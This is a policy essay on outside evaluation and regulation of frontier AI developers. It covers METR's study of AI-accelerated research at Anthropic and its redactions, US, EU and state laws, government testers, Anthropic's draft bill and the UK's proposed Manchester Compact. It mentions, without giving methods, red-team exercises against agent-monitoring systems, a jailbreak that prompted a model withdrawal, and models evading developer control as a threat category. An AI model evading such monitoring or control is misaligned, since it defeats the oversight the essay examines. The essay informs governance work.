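The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR could confidently rule out growth in training compute as the cause. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025.

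The 80% figure affects whether Anthropic crossed its own threshold, which since July has required progress to be double both the old pace and the pace expected without significant help from AI. If progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old pace. AI has then multiplied progress by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, so on this simple reading Anthropic meets the first condition but not the second. If AI's share stayed at 80%, overall progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old pace to meet both. But if progress without AI would have slowed down, as it might when good ideas become harder to find, Anthropic could already meet both conditions.

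Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the argument also covers how much faster researchers must be working. To double the overall rate, Cotra estimates, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

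pace of algorithmic progress = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to increase about four to nine times (the square of two to three). Cotra raises this to roughly ten times because researchers have already used up the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The agreement between these figures is weak evidence, because Cotra's formula is a simple assumption and METR warned in May against relying on employees' impressions of how much AI helps them.

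Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic did not immediately comment on METR's findings when the Associated Press asked. But Cotra notes that earlier that week, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic's public position was therefore already close to METR's.

### What the redactions hid

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but not most of the reasons for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Cotra, the redacted material included METR's reasons for thinking that AI was driving the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, it also included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers learned that METR had found no bottleneck likely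 to stop the acceleration, but could not check how thoroughly it had looked.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a good reason to withhold a training technique, since publishing it could intensify the race that worries METR. But a company could give the same reason for withholding almost any detailed evidence about how it accelerates its research, so the reviewer needs to check each redaction.

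METR had done this for an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR (2026) examined all five redactions and judged that publishing the missing passages would have had drawbacks for Anthropic without significantly improving public understanding. Readers could reasonably accept that verdict without seeing the passages. In November, by contrast, METR told readers that the missing evidence had been central to its conclusions. It listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss in a table, but some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

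Six weeks earlier, Cotra had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Companies could then learn from each other's safety work, and scientists without a financial interest in AI could help set standards. People could also evaluate the evaluators, because it is hard to tell a demanding investigation from a friendly one when the reviewer publishes only a verdict.

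These arguments apply strongly to the acceleration study, because METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Chan and Huamani also report some disagreement within METR's team. A second team with the same data might have reached a different estimate. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary for getting the report at all, and suggested that Congress should want to see the full version.

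### How METR's terms changed

METR's control over its publications has improved, although unevenly. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR still had to assume that Anthropic gave many of its answers in good faith, and thought its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

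| Work | Published | Company's control | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the February report's R&D section | May 2026 | Anthropic could redact the review or veto it | Whether Anthropic had made redactions (it made none) |
| Pilot assessment of four companies | May 2026 | Companies could redact their own information or withdraw silently, but could not veto the public report | Redactions that METR considered highly relevant to its conclusions |
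| Review of the August report's misalignment section | October 2026 | Anthropic could redact the review or veto it | That Anthropic had made no redactions |
| Review of the August report's R&D section, and the acceleration study | November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Whether Anthropic had made redactions, and whether findings depended significantly on them |

The May review went through Anthropic's approval process because METR and Anthropic had signed a confidentiality agreement. METR said then that it wanted future agreements to let companies redact information but not veto a whole review. It had already achieved this in the pilot assessment, where it sent companies a draft one week before publication to notify them rather than to seek their approval, though it made minor edits in response to their comments.

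The veto was still in place in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explained in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had engaged them before announcing a new approach to outside evaluation. They based this fairly light review entirely on Anthropic's internal Risk Report and expected future reviews to have different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the new approach, which gives a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced that METR would publish its results, and said it was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. According to Brinsa, METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions in the November study, though Anthropic could decline individual requests for information.

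Better access also gave Anthropic more to redact. The May review had no redactions, but it relied on a small survey, written answers and summaries of conversations. The November study had many redactions because METR had seen training data and the results of unreleased models. The later arrangement is still better for the public because METR could state that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration, which it could not have established from that report alone.

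Access can also let outsiders test a company's safeguards directly. METR's *Updates* lists two three-week exercises in 2026, one on part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and one on OpenAI's. Both found previously unknown vulnerabilities. These tests depend less on the company's own account than a review of a written argument does, because the testers can see whether an attack gets through.

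### How independent METR is

METR relies on donations, not payment from the companies it evaluates, and it received commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. This funding makes it less vulnerable to financial pressure than a consultant who needs the next contract.

METR depends on companies for access. It uses the free model access it receives for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not depend on a company financially or operationally, and free access creates at least some operational dependence. Access to staff and internal data matters more, because METR could pay for public models but could not buy a company's confidential records.

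METR openly acknowledged that its reliance on good relationships with companies affected the pilot assessment. It let companies withdraw silently and was fairly reluctant to contest redactions. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its conclusions. This would be reasonable if METR treated flattering claims the same way, but it mentions leaving out only unflattering ones.

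Companies could also withdraw silently, so readers of METR's report cannot tell whether a fifth company started and then left. Companies with worrying results have the strongest reason to leave, so the ones that remain could make the industry seem safer than it is.

Withdrawing from outside evaluation has probably become harder for the companies. Chan and Huamani report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for evaluators inside the leading developers and named METR as a suitable one, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the idea. A company that publicly backed this arrangement would attract attention if it withdrew after a critical report, but it could still give the evaluators less information without anyone outside noticing.

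Companies also have legitimate reasons to be cautious about giving outside evaluators access. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator with access to several developers' secrets would be an attractive target, and one serious leak could help the weakest developer catch up.

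### What reporting standards let readers check

METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes two standards that could make outside checks easier to compare. STREAM, which currently focuses on chemical and biological weapons, specifies what information companies should share to show that their evaluations are rigorous. AEF-1 covers independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. METR staff contributed to both standards, and METR itself does the kind of work that AEF-1 covers.

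A standard like STREAM is useful because readers often can't interpret a test score alone. For example, OpenAI's finding that Astra passed some biology tests means much more to a reader who knows which experts set the passing score and how OpenAI counted refusals. If a developer leaves out such details, readers can at least see what is missing and treat the result more cautiously.

Readers can use the three subjects of AEF-1 to examine the evaluator. The November study would do well on access and on METR's control of its conclusions, but much less well on transparency, because of the redactions.

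Evidence can be weak even when it is fully disclosed. In its updated review in May, METR rated the information behind Anthropic's main claims as sufficient but still found significant problems with the reasoning. Evidence like the staff survey also falls outside STREAM's current focus, because the survey was about AI research, not weapons.

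## Supplying evidence to governments

A developer can refuse an outside review, or allow one and then redact the findings, as Anthropic did with METR's study of the company's research. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that limit this freedom by requiring developers to assess severe risks, report incidents and, to differing degrees, keep the promises in their own policies. None of these laws sets a capability level at which a company must stop.

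### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must notify the European Commission of such a model and evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

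The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this. A voluntary code of practice provides more, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. The code's safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios of how the harm could occur (in effect, threat models), tests the model and compares the results with risk tiers. It may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. It sends its evidence and reasoning to the Commission's AI Office in a Model Report, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The public might see only a summary of the report.

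California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An AI model must contribute to the harm in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The definition is therefore a set of very short threat models, and its threshold for harm is much lower than OpenAI's "thousands of deaths".

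Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties for large developers: publishing a safety framework, posting a report before offering a new model to others, sending catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and reporting critical safety incidents. The framework must explain the company's capability thresholds and how it assesses them. According to CalMatters, the assessments sent to the state are summaries. They cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, so California receives some evidence about models the public has never seen.

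New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law because lawmakers replaced much of its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. New York also gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) treats as a central part of the amended law. The department could use this power to ask for more specific evidence than California does.

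| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the government | Model Reports and serious incidents | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use, and critical incidents within 15 days | Disclosure filings, and safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Published | Summaries where necessary | Framework, and a report on each new model | Framework, and a report on each new model |
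| Who sets capability thresholds | The developer, within the code's rules | The developer | The developer |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, and the Commission has had power to fine since 2 August 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

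Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

The EU could fine a developer with a turnover of $20 billion up to $600 million, while California could fine it no more than $1 million for each violation. New York's original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the lower, amended maximums bring the state closer to California. At these levels, bad publicity and the risk of lawsuits probably do more than the fines to make a large developer comply.

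SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A California Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" by comparison, because it relies on transparency.

Both state laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but Congress can override them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would do so for three years.

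### The company's threshold or the state's

California and New York require a company to follow its own policy. A state could instead choose the test and the score at which a model needs stronger safeguards or cannot be released.

The main argument for the first design is that so little is known. Legislators don't have to choose a number that scientists can't agree on, and a company can replace a test as soon as it stops working. A statute that named METR's 2025 tasks would have needed an amendment within about a year. The developer also knows its own model best.

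But the law can then be only as strong as the policies it enforces, and the median policy scored 18% in the study by Stelling and colleagues. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because the state can fine them for breaking a promise but not for never having made it. SB 53 limits this somewhat by requiring a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the company can still make the change.

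A threshold set by the state would apply to every company in its jurisdiction. This matters because Anthropic gave a collective action problem as its reason for dropping its promise to pause. A company that stopped at a legal threshold would know that its competitors in the same jurisdiction had to stop there too. The company also could not reword the threshold as its own model approached it.

The government would need staff who can build such tests, access to models before release, and a way to retire tests that have become too easy. A badly chosen government threshold would also cause more damage than one company's mistake, since every company would have to follow it.

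This approach is most promising for cyberattacks, because their test results are the easiest to check. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued in June that the US government had begun to do this by planning its own cyber benchmark. The article also criticised the administration for not making the scheme binding. For biological weapons, governments would have to choose between written tests that models already pass and laboratory trials that take months. For automated AI research, even Anthropic says that its threshold has been hard to put into practice.

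The EU has taken a middle course. The code specifies the four risks and requires measurable tiers, but the developer decides where to set them. The Commission receives the reasoning behind that decision, so it can question it. This seems the best available arrangement while the tests are changing so quickly, but it relies on the AI Office having enough expertise to notice when a tier is too lenient.

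### Government testers and their powers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of a government department, but no statute gives it a right to examine models, so it depends on companies agreeing to give it access. That access can be extensive. For example, AISI tested OpenAI's models on its hardest simulated network with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. AISI can report its findings to the company, publish them and advise ministers, but it can't stop a release.

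The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, also tests models under voluntary agreements and can't block them. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Commerce Department. But another part of the department administers export controls and can use them to restrict a model.

The EU's AI Office has much stronger legal powers. The Commission can demand a developer's documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Based on the findings, it can order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

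Voluntary access has advantages. Developers have less reason to be guarded with a tester that can't punish them, and AISI's technical reputation gives them a reason to cooperate. But a developer that expects a bad result can delay access or withhold the model version that would show it, and this is when the evidence matters most.

### The June order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing* (Duque, 2026) describes the order as narrower than many in Washington had expected. Trump had pulled an earlier draft hours before a planned signing in May, over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China.

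The order set up a voluntary framework for developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to a critic quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. Thirty days is enough for many cyber tests, since AISI's runs against its hardest network took hours, but it would have been too short for METR's first review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, which took 63 days from start to publication.

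The law firm HSF Kramer says in *License to model* (2026) that the order focuses on cyber capabilities and other national security concerns, and expressly creates no licensing or permit requirement. The order calls for benchmarks to identify "covered frontier models", but the government had not published the procedures, standards or definitions by July. The Center for American Progress says in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to release it.

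A government has reason to keep parts of a cyber test secret, since developers could train their models on published tasks and attackers could learn from them. It can still publish other parts of the framework, such as the threshold, the kind of evidence that counts and the right of appeal, without revealing the test questions.

### Two withdrawn models and a limited release

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the action as a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

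Little evidence for the decision is publicly known. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that a jailbreak report from Amazon had apparently prompted it, and that the government had used no formal testing process or agreed threshold. To judge the danger, officials would also need to know whether the jailbreak worked across many requests, what the model then provided, and how much more a real attacker could do with it. The government may have had such evidence without publishing it, but Anthropic's competitors could not learn from the case what result would lead the government to have their own models withdrawn.

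Transformer also argued that the government's poor relationship with Anthropic made the government's motive hard to judge. A published threshold would have helped officials as much as the company, because they could have cited it when critics accused them of punishing a firm they disliked.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of trusted organisations vetted by the federal government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration, while HSF Kramer reports it as a request to stagger the release. OpenAI treated all three models as High for cyberattacks under its own policy, which could explain why the government would ask. But the government had not published its criteria, so outsiders could not tell whether the models met them.

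The Center for American Progress concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only". Another article in Just Security had argued that the administration could not lawfully create a licensing scheme without an existing statutory power or a new act of Congress, and that the courts would quickly block an attempt. The Anthropic case shows a way around this obstacle, because export control law already exists and a company that has seen the government use it against a competitor has good reason to agree to a "voluntary" request.

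The government's speed counts in its favour, because a statute that required formal tests, notice and a hearing could leave a dangerous model available for weeks. In other fields, the usual solution is an emergency power that expires unless officials justify it, and one of the bills circulating in Washington by the autumn included a similar power.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed another voluntary agreement, this one on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Axios summed up its terms as "police yourselves" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The White House was also considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

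Anthropic showed lawmakers a confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

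*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a court order under the bill could halt a model for 45 days. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

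"Imminent" is a very hard standard for a capability evaluation to meet. A test can show that a model would help someone build a weapon, but not that anyone is about to try. If courts read the word strictly, the government would have to wait for evidence of a plot or of a model already escaping, even though testing before release is meant to let it act earlier. The list of causes also omits chemical weapons and automated AI research, both of which appear in Anthropic's own policy.

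Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release. That is plausible given what the Commerce Department had done in June without having to meet such a standard. Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

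### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive set out a stronger plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation built on five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in more detail:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
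2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test frontier models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.
3. Evaluators work inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A "speed limit" prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement. One way to do this is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help improve its successors.
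5. Legislation moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Under the second principle, the government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was "unacceptable", but it would have to follow a defined administrative process. The principle drops the October draft's requirement that the risk be imminent, and it covers models that a company never releases. It would also have applied to the situation in June, but with a procedure that Anthropic could have contested.

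The essay doesn't say what makes a risk unacceptable, so Congress or an agency would have to decide. They could rely on companies' thresholds or write their own, the same choice the states faced.

The waiting period would last 60 to 90 days, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). That fits the pace of METR's reviews of Anthropic fairly well. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which is long enough for quick tests but not for such a review. It also delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment.

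Amodei wants a law because, he argues, voluntary restraint fails if a single company defects. This also answers critics such as Karpf (2026), who asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Amodei also says that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not shield companies from lawsuits. The October draft would have overridden some state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with Amodei on both points, arguing that people harmed by a model need a remedy and that states should be able to respond to new dangers.

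### The "regulatory capture" objection

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote the argument that testing and audits are fixed costs that a big laboratory can absorb, especially if it sells a single family of models, but that they don't suit the many small custom models businesses are building.

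Sacks is right about fixed costs. If compliance cost $10 million a year (an invented figure), it would take 2% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million and 0.05% of one earning $20 billion. How much this matters depends on whom the law covers. The main duties in California's and New York's laws and Anthropic's October draft apply only to companies above a $500 million revenue threshold, which leaves out nearly all startups. A federal law with a similar threshold would mostly burden companies that can afford it, though a firm just above the threshold would still be at a disadvantage.

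Exempting small companies also has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. A threshold based on what a model can do would catch these models, which a revenue threshold would miss.

Sacks's objection also doesn't explain why a company seeking an advantage would ask the government to take the power to block that company's training runs. The October draft gives a better reason to suspect capture, because the companies pay the evaluators and the grounds for blocking a model are narrow. Lawmakers can address both problems by paying evaluators from a common fund and setting the blocking standard themselves.

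Congress had passed none of this by early December. Democrats take control of both chambers in January and say AI regulation will be a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto anything they passed, and that a bipartisan majority large enough to override a veto was possible but unlikely.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain is pursuing an international agreement. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that the UK would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives its four guardrails:

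- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

The second and third resemble duties already in European and American law, so they are probably the easiest to agree on. The guardrails don't specify who chooses the experts, what result would count as a failure or what would happen next. AISI may provide some of this information, as it is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and its evaluations to AI companies, which remain free to decline.

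A letter that AISI sent to Burnham the day before his announcement shows how difficult the first guardrail will be. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes AISI's directors as writing that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and reports that they said no reliable evidence suggests current safety techniques can ensure the safety of more capable systems. Governments could still agree to test for dangerous abilities and to require safeguards when they find them, but on AISI's account they could not yet write a test that a model would pass only if it was under control.
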